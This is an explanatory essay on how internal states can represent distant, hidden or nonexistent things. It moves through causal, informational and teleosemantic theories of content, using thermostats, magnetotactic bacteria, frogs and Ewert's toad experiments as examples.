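# How goal-directed systems represent and steer distant and absent states of the world

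## Representation, distance and absence

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a state of a system that is about something and can be correct or incorrect, or satisfied or unsatisfied. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and it is incorrect if the sky is clear. A desire for chocolate is about chocolate, and it is unsatisfied until the person gets some. As Martínez explains in *Mental Representation* (2025), cognitive scientists posit such states to explain how a person, an animal or a machine manages some task. They look for something inside the system that stands for something relevant to the task, usually outside the system. What is represented is often distant in space or time. Scrub jays return to food they have hidden, and people make plans for next year or argue about dinosaurs. It is not obvious how an internal state can be about such things, or how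 a system that can act directly only on what is next to it manages to change some of them.

### The thermostat

An old-fashioned room thermostat is a simple example of the difficulty. According to Explain that Stuff's *Thermostats*, it contains a strip of brass bolted to iron. Brass expands more than iron when heated, so the strip bends as it warms. When cool, the strip is straight and completes an electrical circuit that keeps the heating on. When it gets hot enough, it bends away and breaks the circuit, which turns the heating off.

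The strip in a thermostat bends with its own temperature. People still read the bend as a sign of the room's temperature, which usually works because the air in the room warms the strip. The dial setting is more puzzling because it can concern a temperature the room does not have. Someone may set the dial to 20 degrees when the room is at 15, and if the boiler is broken, the room may never reach 20.

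In *Teleology*, a short book on goals and functions in nature, Tugby writes that the strip's function is to gauge temperature. This could mean the temperature of the metal, the air inside the casing or the air in the room, which mostly warm and cool together.

The bend is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, if anything does. We can discuss a vehicle without deciding what it represents, or even whether it represents anything. The content is what is represented as being so, for instance that the room is at 15 degrees. The referent is the thing or state in the world that the representation is about, here the room's actual temperature. A representation can have content without a referent. For example, a child can believe that Santa Claus lives at the North Pole, although Santa Claus does not exist.

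A lamp placed under the thermostat warms the strip, which breaks the circuit and lets the room go cold. If the strip's bend represents the temperature of the room, its content is false and it misrepresents the room. If the bend represents the temperature of the strip, there is no error, since the strip is warm. The physical events are the same in both cases, so whether an error has occurred depends on what the bend represents. This is why philosophers treat content and error together. Many regard the capacity for error as essential to representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example that a state counts as a belief that today is sunny only if it is true when the day is sunny and false when it is not.

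The dial can also fail to match the room, but if the dial is set to 20 and the room is at 15, the room is what should change. Philosophers use the term "direction of fit" for whether a state should match the world, as a belief should, or the world should come to match the state, as with a goal. Elizabeth Anscombe gives the example of a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list, but a shopper who has bought the wrong goods can't fix his mistake that way.

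The distinction goes under several names. Martínez speaks of indicative and imperative content, while Ward, in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026), contrasts descriptive states, which carry information about the world, with directive ones, which shape what a system does. Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) presents the distinction as the most influential modern version of David Hume's claim that a desire, unlike a belief, is not a copy of anything, but rejects it as an account of what beliefs and desires are. One difficulty is that a forecast of rain and a wish for rain both fail if tomorrow is dry, and in both cases one could fault the weather. Still, the forecaster was mistaken, while the person wishing was only disappointed. Direction of fit can capture this difference in whether the state or the world should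 change when the two disagree, even if it can't define belief and desire.

### Why a state represents, and why it represents this

So far this report has assumed that the bend in the thermostat represents the room. Two separate questions are whether the bend represents anything and, if it does, why it represents the room. Philosophers call the first the representational status question and the second the content question. Martínez gives examples from the brain. Many neuroscientists think that the activity of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, is a representation, but almost nobody thinks the colour of those neurons is one, which is a difference in status. If the activity is a representation, the content question is why it represents places and not days of the week. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example of the content question,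 which is what makes a thought about horses a thought about horses and not about sheep.

Theorists disagree about which states count as representations. They agree that river pebbles are not representations and that some activity in the visual system probably is. Martínez reports that they dispute cases in between, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals bacteria use to sense how many of them are present. The philosopher William Ramsey, whose 2007 book is Ward's starting point, holds that a state is not a representation if it merely responds reliably to some condition. Immune systems respond reliably to infections, for example, but we would not say that their job is to represent infections. Ramsey calls such a state a relay switch, and a bimetallic strip is literally a switch.

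Ward similarly counts a directive state as a representation only if it could bring about its outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. An intention to get a missing ingredient, for example, might lead someone to the shop, the neighbour or the garden. A dial that can only run one boiler would presumably fail her test, so the thermostat may not be a representing system by stricter standards. It is still a useful example, because trying to say what the strip would be about raises all the puzzles about the content of richer states.

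The content of a state cannot simply be whatever causes it, because the state could then never be false. Martínez shows this with a toy theory that he says no one has ever endorsed: a representation R has the content C if and only if C causes R. The theory seems to fit photographs, since the colours on a photograph's surface seem to represent the visible features of whatever produced them. But suppose that red walls cause a perceptual state, and that a white wall under a hidden red bulb causes it too. Under the toy theory, the state's content must be something like "this wall is either red, or white and lit by a red bulb", which is true in both cases. Any cause that might have counted as a mistaken one becomes part of the content. Similarly, with the lamp under the thermostat, the bend would be about a warm room or a nearby lamp.

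A causal theorist can try to add a condition that separates proper causes from improper ones, and much of the modern literature consists of attempts to do so. Distance and absence make this harder in different ways.

### Distance

The terms proximal and distal mean nearer to and further from the system, and there is more than one way of being near. Along a causal chain, one thing is more distal than another, relative to some state, when it affects the state only by way of the other. For the thermostat part of the chain runs:

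room air → air in the casing → temperature of the strip → bend

The temperature of the room affects the bend of a thermostat's strip only by changing the temperature of the strip, so the room is causally further from the bend. Causal distance depends on the links in between rather than on physical distance, so the air in the casing is still one link further back than the strip's temperature, even though it touches the strip. The chain also continues from the bend through the circuit, the boiler and the radiators to the air in the room, which makes room temperature both a distal cause and a distal effect of the bend.

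Distance in space and distance in time vary independently of the number of stages a signal passes through. Light from a star may have travelled for centuries across empty space and passed through very few stages, while a telephone call to the next room goes through many. Someone who sits at the kitchen table remembering the breakfast they ate there is separated from it by hours but not by space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist although she has never seen him. Jospin may be far from her in space, in time or in the number of stages between them, and her belief is still about him.

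On a causal theory, every link in the chain is a candidate for what the state at its end is about. If being a cause were enough, the bend in the thermostat's strip would be about the strip's temperature, the air in the casing, the air in the room, and the boiler. The distality problem is to explain why a state is about a distant cause and not about the nearer ones that carry its effect. It matters outside thermostats because we do single out the distant cause. A person who sees a chair across the room sees a solid object some way off, not a stream of light or a pattern of firing in the retina, and otherwise would not try to walk over and sit on it. Neuroscientists do the same when they describe activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, as representing the yellow of a taxi and not the activity in the earlier visual area V1 that helped produce it. Martínez lists this among the constraints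 that any theory of representation has to respect.

### Absence

A chair across the room is distant but present, and light from it reaches the viewer. Many other things that a system represents are absent. Ward cites a number of authors who hold the common view that a state represents something only if the state can occur in that thing's absence. On this view, my state represents a bagel only if I could be in it with no bagel in front of me, perhaps because I am imagining one. A state that occurs exactly when its cause is present cannot misrepresent it.

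The mildest kind of absence is that of something that exists now but is hidden. A jay's buried food still exists, but light and smell from it may not reach the jay when the bird is elsewhere. A causal theorist can reply that the jay saw the food when burying it, which explains how the memory began. But if a thief moves the food the next day, the theft makes the memory wrong without having any effect on the jay. A theory based only on what caused the memory cannot explain how it became wrong.

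The distality problem is acute for thoughts about things that no longer exist, such as dinosaurs. A causal chain of some kind links dinosaurs to anyone who thinks about them today, but it also includes fossils, museum casts, textbooks and schoolteachers, which are much closer to the thinker. This makes it hard to explain why the thought is about dinosaurs rather than one of these nearer causes. The jay can fly back and check, but nobody can renew contact with a dinosaur, so any further evidence has to come through the surviving traces.

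Something that does not yet exist cannot cause the state that represents it, because causes do not come after their effects. Sometimes a common cause links the two instead. Falling air pressure today leads both to the forecast and to tomorrow's rain, although neither produces the other. With a goal, the state can help to cause what it represents, but this explains why a thermostat dial is about a room at 20 degrees only in cases where the heating succeeds. When the boiler is broken, the room never reaches 20 degrees, yet the dial is still set to 20. Tugby makes a similar point about functions, arguing that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. He uses this to answer an old objection that explaining things by their ends would require the future to act on the past. If the end never comes about, there is nothing in the future to do the acting. This leaves open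 how a present state can be directed at an outcome that never occurs, which is the central difficulty about goals.

Santa Claus is a harder case still, because there is no causal link in either direction between him and a child's thoughts about him, and there never will be. Those thoughts are caused by stories, pictures and men in red coats, so the toy theory implies that they are about those things. A defender might reply that the idea of Santa combines ideas of beards, sleighs and reindeer, each of which has caused somebody's idea of it. This may well explain where the parts of the idea came from. It is less helpful in explaining the name, which is supposed to pick out one individual, or the thought of an older child who correctly believes that Santa Claus does not exist. If being about something is a relation to a cause, it is unclear what that true thought is about.

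### The puzzle

Franz Brentano introduced this problem to modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He held that every mental phenomenon is directed toward an object, and that nothing merely physical is. Philosophers now call this directedness intentionality, from the Latin *tendere*, which suggests aiming a bow. The term has no special connection with intending to do something, and applies to fears and memories as much as to plans. Brentano also wrote of the "intentional inexistence" of the object, which readers have taken to mean that the object exists within the mind, that it may not exist, or both. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, warns that analytic philosophers in particular have misread him on this.

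An appendix that Brentano added in 1911 is clearer about the difficulty. For one thing to be larger than another, both must exist, and likewise for one thing to cause another. With thinking it is different. The thinker must exist, but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all." Brentano concluded that thought might not be a true relation, only something like one, and he suggested the word "quasi-relational". (His comparison needs a small repair, since a cause need only have existed, as the dinosaurs did. Santa Claus does not meet even that condition.)

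One can state the resulting puzzle as a conflict between three claims, each of which looks hard to deny.

1. Only physical causes that reach a system, where and when it is, can move it.
2. What its states are about is often not among those causes. It may be far off, hidden, gone, still to come, or nothing at all.
3. What its states are about seems to matter, both to what the system does and to whether it is right.

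Suppose one thermostat hangs in a cold room and another hangs in a warm room with an ice pack pressed against its casing, so that their strips are at exactly the same temperature. Both strips bend by the same amount, closing their circuits and running their boilers. If the bend represents room temperature, the first thermostat is correct and the second is not, even though nothing inside them differs at that moment. Correctness therefore seems to depend on the room's temperature, which affects the mechanism only through the temperature of the strip.

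Few people would give up the first claim, because that would mean accepting causes that act across a gap or backwards in time. The second is close to plain observation. Some cognitive scientists do try to manage without the third. Martínez describes their account of catching a ball, in which the catcher runs so as to keep the ball's apparent motion constant and never needs to work out where it will land. Ward quotes a test from Tim van Gelder, a critic of computational theories of mind, that challenges those who keep the third claim. If describing a system as representing explains nothing new, there is no reason to suppose that it represents.

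An explanation in terms of metal and current is probably enough for a single click of a single thermostat, but it is less satisfying over a whole winter. Room temperature predicts fairly well when the boiler will run, and it does so equally for an electronic thermostat with no metal strip. The explanation in terms of metal also gives no basis for saying that the thermostat with the ice pack on it is getting something wrong.

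Most people who want to keep all three claims try to explain how a referent can matter without acting on the system at the time. For instance, teleological theories hold that content depends partly on what an item was selected for, and their defenders usually accept that two beings could be physically identical from the skin inward and still differ in what their states refer to. This allows states to refer to distant things. But the two beings would make the same movements in the same surroundings, so anyone who takes this approach still has to show how a difference in content could help explain what either of them does.

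## Information about distant causes

The strip in a thermostat usually bends when the room is warm, so anyone who looks at the bend can learn something about the room. The simplest explanation of how the bend could be about the room is that a state is about whatever it carries information about. The proposal is appealing because information, in this sense, does not depend on anyone interpreting it. Tree rings carried information about a tree's age before anyone counted them. If carrying information were all it took for a state to be about something, trees, thermostats and brains would all have such states, and there would be little left to explain.

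### Mutual information

The standard measure in information theory is mutual information, which is how much, on average, learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x|y) / p(x) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of values, p(x,y) is the probability that the two values occur together, and p(x|y) is the probability of x given y. The answer is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero.

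Suppose the boiler is off and the state of the room, D, depends on the weather, so that the room is warm half the time and cold half the time. The room warms or cools the strip, whose temperature is P, but 10% of the time sunshine or a draught gives the strip the opposite temperature to the room. The strip's position, R, is bent or straight depending on its temperature, but 5% of the time the strip sticks in the wrong position. R fails to match D when exactly one of these errors occurs, since two errors cancel out. The chance of this is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14. For binary variables like these, with an error rate of e, the mutual information is 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

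| Pair | Chance of a mismatch | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Bend and strip temperature (R and P) | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| Strip temperature and room (P and D) | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Bend and room (R and D) | 14% | 0.42 bits |

The bend carries more information about the strip than about the room, and other error rates could not have reversed this. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, if D affects R only by way of P, then I(D;R) can never be greater than I(P;R). To see why, consider the information that R carries about D and P together. One can split it up in two ways:

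I(P;R) + I(D;R|P) = I(D;R) + I(P;R|D)

The term I(D;R|P) is what the bend adds about the room for someone who already knows the strip's temperature. This is zero, because the room affects the bend only through the strip. The term I(P;R|D) is what the bend adds about the strip for someone who already knows the room's temperature, and it cannot be negative. So I(P;R) is at least as large as I(D;R). Here the difference is 0.30 bits, which is there because the bend also reflects the sunshine and draughts that reach the strip. The two are equal only if the bend adds nothing about the strip once the room's temperature is known, for example when the strip always matches the room. (A matching inequality holds for a system's influence on distant things.)

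If a state is about whatever it carries most information about, the bend is about the strip rather than the room. Adding stages between the room and the strip can only reduce the information the bend carries about the room.

### Indication

Mutual information is an average over everything that might happen, so it is awkward to use it to define the content of a single state. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), points out that one can average the amounts of information in two messages, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He proposed instead that a particular signal carries the information that something is so if the probability of its being so is one given the signal, and would be less than one without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there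 is petrol left only if its reading makes that certain.

Dretske's definition also depended on what the receiver already knows. But knowledge is itself about things, so a theory meant to explain aboutness cannot start from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that leaves out the receiver's knowledge, for the relation Dretske later called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if and only if C obtains and, assuming certain channel conditions hold, the probability of C given R is one.

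Channel conditions are the background we treat as fixed when we ask what information a signal carries. The spring in a voltmeter might weaken one day, but as long as we take its stiffness for granted, the needle indicates the voltage. Dretske accepts that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what we take for granted. How distant a cause a signal indicates depends on how much of the causal chain we hold fixed. If we assume only that a thermostat's strip never sticks, its bend indicates the temperature of the strip. If we also assume that only the room heats or cools the strip, the bend indicates the temperature of the room as well.

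Without those assumptions the bend indicates neither temperature, because a probability of 0.95 or 0.86 is less than 1. Dretske had reasons for this seemingly strict requirement. Suppose we lowered the threshold to 0.9. The bend would then carry the information that the strip is warm (0.95), and the strip's warmth would carry the information that the room is warm (0.9), but the bend would not carry the information that the room is warm (0.86). This would violate Dretske's "xerox principle", the principle that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He also thought that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. For example, if someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we do not know that it is red, even though the probability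 is 0.94.

*Probability and information* (1983), a commentary in the same journal, objects that some errors have no identifiable cause and will persist whatever we do, so a theory of observation should allow for them. I(D;R) does, since it is compatible with any error rate. But neither notion of information explains what makes something an error.

### Error and the disjunction problem

Indication cannot be false, because a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. If a lamp under the thermostat bends the strip in a cold room, a channel condition has failed, so the bend indicates nothing about the room rather than falsely indicating that it is warm. Beliefs, however, can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* compares Colleen's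 measles spots with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles". If the spots mean measles, Colleen has measles, but the sentence has the same meaning even if she is well.

Mutual information also leaves out error. The 14% of cases in which the bend fails to match the room reduce the amount of information, but nothing in the measure makes them incorrect. A strip that bent the other way, and so failed to match the room 86% of the time, would carry the same 0.42 bits, because mutual information measures how well one could work out the room's temperature from the bend, and one could do this equally well with either strip.

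The same thing happens in signalling games, which are simple models of communication. A sender who knows the state of the world chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. The meaning of a signal can differ from what the receiver infers from it. Suppose a boy says "I've brushed my teeth" only when he hasn't. His mother has noticed this, so she infers that his teeth are dirty and sends him back to the bathroom. She would draw the same inference if an honest child told her "I haven't brushed my teeth". If the meaning of a signal were what the receiver infers, the two signals would have the same meaning and both would be true, even though the boy is lying. His mother can tell that he is lying only because she understands what he is claiming.

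The toy causal theory, which made the white wall under a red bulb part of the content of seeing red, rules out error in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. Cats usually cause this belief, but this time a small fox did, so on such a theory the belief represents only that a cat or a small fox is present, which is true. If a raccoon later causes the same belief, its content will include raccoons too. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name associated with Jerry Fodor, because the theory produces contents with an "or" in them where there should be none.

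The disjunction problem can arise even when no one is mistaken. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may cause someone to think of a dog. The person has made no error, but the content of the thought is not "dog or question". For reasons like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* suggest that it may be too quick to treat the disjunction problem and the possibility of false belief as two aspects of the same problem.

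Probabilities help with some of this if we take a state to be about the condition that makes the state most likely. Suppose cats produce Joan's belief 80% of the time and small foxes 5% of the time. The rate for "a cat or a fox" falls somewhere in between, so on this approach the belief is about cats. Robert Rupert, Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith have proposed theories that compare statistical connections broadly in this way. The reverse comparison, which picks whatever is most probable given the state, doesn't help because "a cat or a fox" is always at least as probable as "a cat".

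Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, agree that these theories allow for occasional mistakes, but argue that they cannot allow for some frequent ones. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. A predator might have a brain state that makes it leave bees alone, and bees and droneflies might each trigger that state 60% of the time. Bees would then not make the state more likely than droneflies do, so under these theories the state would not be about bees. If bees then evolved to look a little less like typical bees, the state would be about droneflies. That would make it hard to explain why the predator leaves the insects alone, since droneflies are good food. One could reply that the state is about anything that looks like a bee, rather than about either insect. This may be plausible for a simple animal, but it is less so for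 people, who can think about bees as well as about how bees look. It also makes the state about the insect's appearance, which is closer to the eye in the causal chain than the insect itself.

### Symmetry

Mutual information is the same in both directions. If the bend carries 0.42 bits about the room, the room carries 0.42 bits about the bend. A street map and a town also carry equal information about each other, but the town does not represent the map. Philosophers have raised the same objection to theories on which pictures and thoughts represent things by resembling them, because a man resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him. Indication is not always symmetrical, since smoke may guarantee fire without fire guaranteeing smoke. But two conditions that guarantee each other also indicate each other.

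An obvious repair is to require that a state's referent be one of its causes. Artiga and Sebastián report that Eliasmith adds a causal requirement to deal with states that share a common cause. For example, two thermostats in one room carry information about each other, but neither is about the other. The requirement also explains why the town is not about the map. It works less well for a thermostat with its boiler on, because the bend in its metal strip and the room's temperature then affect each other. Even where causation runs in only one direction, a state usually has many causes.

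### The distality problem in full

The thermostat's causal chain also runs back beyond the room to the weather that warms it. Each link makes the later ones more likely and affects the strip's bend only through the links in between. A full solution to the distality problem therefore has to pick out the room, rather than the weather or the strip, as what the thermostat represents.

Indication does not single out one link in a causal chain as what a signal is about. Dretske gives the example of a doorbell. If the sound reaching his ears carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound carries both pieces of information. This leaves the bell and the button equally good candidates for what the sound is about. When the chain is noisy, mutual information distinguishes between the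 links, but it is highest for the nearest one, which for a brain state is usually another brain state. Artiga and Sebastián discuss an area of the visual system that neuroscientists usually describe as representing faces. They argue that theories based on mutual information would make its activity be about earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes.

Nor does it help to consider only causes that operate under normal conditions. Good light may prevent Joan from mistaking foxes for cats, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of a similar case, the animal's image on the retina causes the state in good light too. Fodor tried something more ambitious, his asymmetric dependency theory. Foxes cause "cat" thoughts only because cats do. If cats stopped causing them, foxes would stop as well, but not the other way round. So cats are the more basic cause, and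 the thought is about cats. This deals neatly with the fox. But suppose that cats cause the thought by way of a single kind of retinal image. If cats came to look different they would no longer cause the thought, although the old image still would. If the image stopped causing it, cats would stop too. By Fodor's test, then, the image is more basic than the cat. (Having several cues for one thing complicates this, but does not obviously rescue the theory.)

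Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, asked whether any theory that uses only probabilities and the order of causes could do better. They used a lenient test, on which a theory handles the distality problem if it picks out the middle link of such a chain, and not the links on either side, for even one possible set of probabilities. They examined eight simple theories, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. None could handle both the distality problem and the disjunction problem.

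Only one of the simple theories handled distality. On that theory, a state is about whatever is most probable given the state, which can be a distant condition because a distant condition may be more common than a nearer one. In one example, the middle link in the causal chain has a probability of 0.68 given the state, and the nearest link 0.63. But on the same theory, a state is always about "a cat or a fox" rather than "a cat". A theory based on mutual information failed because of the data-processing inequality.

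Roche and Sober eventually found a formula that passes both tests. It squares a condition's probability given the state and subtracts the square of the condition's prior probability. They call it "rather strange-looking" and ask why one should square the probabilities instead of cubing them. It also fails when cats and foxes each make the state more likely, as is surely usual when someone mistakes one for the other. They do not think this is a reason to give up on probabilistic theories altogether, and their proofs do not cover every possible formula, but this one gives little reason to expect that probabilities will be enough.

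Theories of content still need information. If the bend were independent of the room's temperature, the thermostat could control the room only by luck. Even with 0.42 bits of information about whether the room is warm, a guess based on the bend alone could be right at most 86% of the time. Dretske calls information the raw material out of which minds were made. But the bend carries information about the strip, the room and the weather, so something else has to determine which of these it represents. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that functions could do this. The thermostat example makes this attractive, because people install thermostats to control the temperature of rooms, not of metal strips.

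## Biological function and what a signal is about

A thermostat's strip has the function of registering room temperature because its designers intended it to. Such intentions cannot fully explain content, because they are themselves about something, and that would need explaining too. Nobody designed brains, either. If functions are to explain what brain states are about, an item must be able to have them without anyone intending it to. Most philosophers who take this approach, known as teleosemantics, derive such functions from natural selection.

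### Selected functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference by asking why hearts are there. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise made no difference. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The selection has to be fairly recent. Penguins' flippers are not for flying, even though selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs because they were good for flying.

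Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a broader definition that also covers words, tools and learned behaviour. Roughly, an item has F as a function if either of these conditions holds:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
2. A device with the function of doing F produced the item, and the device normally gets F done by producing items like it.

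The second condition allows new things to have functions. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives the example of a chameleon on a brown branch. Its skin may never have been exactly that shade before, but the colour still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured a mechanism that matches the skin to whatever is behind it. Millikan calls this a derived function.

Because a function depends on history, an item can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a defective can opener may never open a can. Millikan contrasts this with Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On that account, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. A heart that cannot pump would not have the function of pumping, so its failure to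 pump would not be a malfunction. Some of Cummins's supporters reply that biology can do without the concept of malfunction. A theory of content has more difficulty doing without it, because teleosemanticists hope to explain error as a kind of malfunction.

One objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, long before Darwin, so "function" cannot mean "selected effect". Millikan replies that she is not describing what people mean by the word, just as a chemist who says that water is H₂O is not describing what people have always meant by "water". She gives the same reply to the objection that, on her definition, the heart of an exact double of a person formed by accident would have no function. Neander also defends selected functions, but she thinks conceptual analysis, which Millikan rejects, has an important place in the philosophy of science.

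Selection can also happen within a lifetime. Papineau points out that no genes exist specifically to make him want a new iPhone. But a rat's habit of pressing a lever can persist because pressing has brought food, so the habit has a function for much the same reason as the heart does. Justin Garson argues that something similar happens in the brain when some connections survive and others disappear.

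### The function of indicating

In 1986 Dretske combined functions with his earlier account of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his starting idea was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Indication can't be false, but a state with the function of indicating a condition may occur when that condition is absent, in which case it misrepresents.

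Dretske tested the idea against the example of sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. Oxygen harms these bacteria. The magnets line the bacteria up with the Earth's magnetic field, which slopes down into the ground in the northern hemisphere, so bacteria there swim along it to sediment that contains little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it upwards and die.

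Whether this is a mistake depends on how we describe the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, the bar magnet makes them misrepresent it. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working correctly, because the bar magnet has changed that field. The history of selection fits both descriptions, since ancestral bacteria found safe water by following the field. The distality problem therefore arises for functions as well as for correlations.

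Even if the bacteria could also find oxygen-free water by avoiding light, their state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light" rather than the water itself. Dretske answered that, to clearly represent a distant thing, a creature must be able to learn any number of new cues to it. A rat that keeps learning new signs of food has no fixed list of nearby conditions that its state could be about, while the food stays the same. On this view the bacteria do not clearly represent anything, and neither does a frog if its way of detecting prey is innate and fixed.

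The requirement seems too strong, because it would deny determinate content to any innate perceptual system, and Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988. It may not work even for the rat. At any given time the rat has learned only a limited number of cues, so one could say that its state is about whichever of them is present. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that appealing to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's later version also fails to derive representation from correlation and function, though he thinks parts of the failure suggest a better theory.

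### What the consumer needs

Millikan pays more attention to how a system uses a state. On her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, which responds to it. The two may be parts of one animal or different animals, as when one beaver slaps its tail on the water and the others dive for cover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the content of a signal depends on the past occasions when consumers of that kind performed their function in the way that led selection to preserve them. The signal represents whatever it had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumer to succeed as it did. Diving helped beavers when there was danger, so the slap represents danger when and where it occurs.

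In the bacterium, the consumer is the machinery that propels it. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped its ancestors because it took them away from oxygen. The university lecture notes *PHL471* therefore give the content, on Millikan's theory, as something like "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen". The signal has this content even though oxygen has no effect on the magnets. When the bar magnet leads the bacterium upwards, towards the oxygen, the content is false.

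The same method applies to a frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a signal that its prey-catching system uses. The prey-catching system's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it succeeded when the signal coincided with food. So the signal represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake.

This approach easily explains how a signal can be about something distal, because a frog is fed by its prey and not by light or retinal images. It also doesn't require the signal to be reliable. Papineau imagines that vervet monkeys give their eagle alarm mostly in response to clouds and aeroplanes. A needless glance upwards does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal, so the alarm would be worth having even if it were usually false. He compares the alarm to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although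 nearly all of them die without doing so. The same reasoning applies to the predator that confuses bees with harmless droneflies. Leaving the insects alone benefited its ancestors only when the insects were bees, so its state can be about bees even if droneflies cause it just as often.

Papineau gives a general schema for theories of this kind. Suppose a consumer has the function of achieving an end E, and responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B achieves E. For a person, the end is whatever would satisfy the desire behind the action. If I want food and go to the fridge, the belief I act on is that there is food in the fridge, because that would ensure that going there gets me food.

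The trip also depends on my beliefs about where the fridge is and whether I can open it. Papineau handles this by applying the schema to whole sets of beliefs, then comparing sets that share a belief to find what that belief contributes. It is less clear how to handle conditions I have no beliefs about. The trip might fail without normal gravity, but my belief about the fridge isn't about gravity.

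A false belief can also lead to success by luck. A thirsty monkey heads for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Papineau says the monkey got what it wanted, but the belief did not perform its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

A further question is which of the frog's successes determines what its signal represents. Catching an insect is useful only if the frog then swallows and digests it, so one could say that the signal represents an insect, something to fill the stomach, a source of nutrients, or even an aid to reproduction. Papineau replies that each part of an animal has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect that part is supposed to have. A heart that pumps well is working properly even if the lungs fail to supply oxygen, and the prey-catching system is working properly even if the frog can't digest the fly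 it catches. The system's specific function is to catch flying insects, so the signal represents a flying insect. Papineau had thought the signal had no determinate content until he saw how to use the notion of a specific function, which he took from Neander. The notion is harder to apply to the bacterium, whose propulsion most immediately pushes it forwards and only later brings it to oxygen-free water.

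On this approach, content also helps explain why actions succeed. Papineau observes that we could explain why someone puts lobster traps in a particular bay by describing only nerves and muscles. To explain why they catch lobsters, it helps to know that they correctly believed there were lobsters there. However, a physical duplicate of that person with no history of selection would catch just as many. Papineau replies that no such duplicates exist, and that understanding a complicated mechanism requires considering what its parts are for.

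### Ewert's toads

Neander's 2017 theory starts from what a sensory system responds to. Her main example is the common toad. In the 1960s, the German neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began studying how it catches prey.

Ewert moved pieces of dark card around a toad in a glass container and counted how often it turned towards them. A thin strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, attracted the toad strongly. When the same strip stood upright and moved sideways, it hardly attracted the toad at all. Toads also turned towards small squares, but large ones made them duck or turn away. The toad's response therefore depended on a combination of size, shape and direction of movement.

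He also recorded from the toad's brain. Some neurons in the retina and thalamus were sensitive to parts of this combination, but the neurons that best matched the behaviour were a class called T5(2), in a midbrain area called the optic tectum. These fired most for the worm-like strip, less for squares and least for the upright strip. Electrically stimulating the tectum could make a toad turn and snap with no prey present.

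Neander takes the content of such signals from the features that the visual system evolved to respond to. By "respond" she means that something causes the system to do something else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her theory, a sensory state R represents a condition C, and not some nearer condition P, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
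2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not vice versa.

Neander's second condition is her answer to the distality problem. A frog's visual system responds to objects by responding to the light they reflect, and not the other way round, so its signal is about the object. The signal isn't about food, because the frog's eyes aren't sensitive to whether something is nutritious, and selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. On Neander's theory, the signal represents something small, dark and moving. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier says that on the same theory, the toad's T5(2) firing has the content "wormy".

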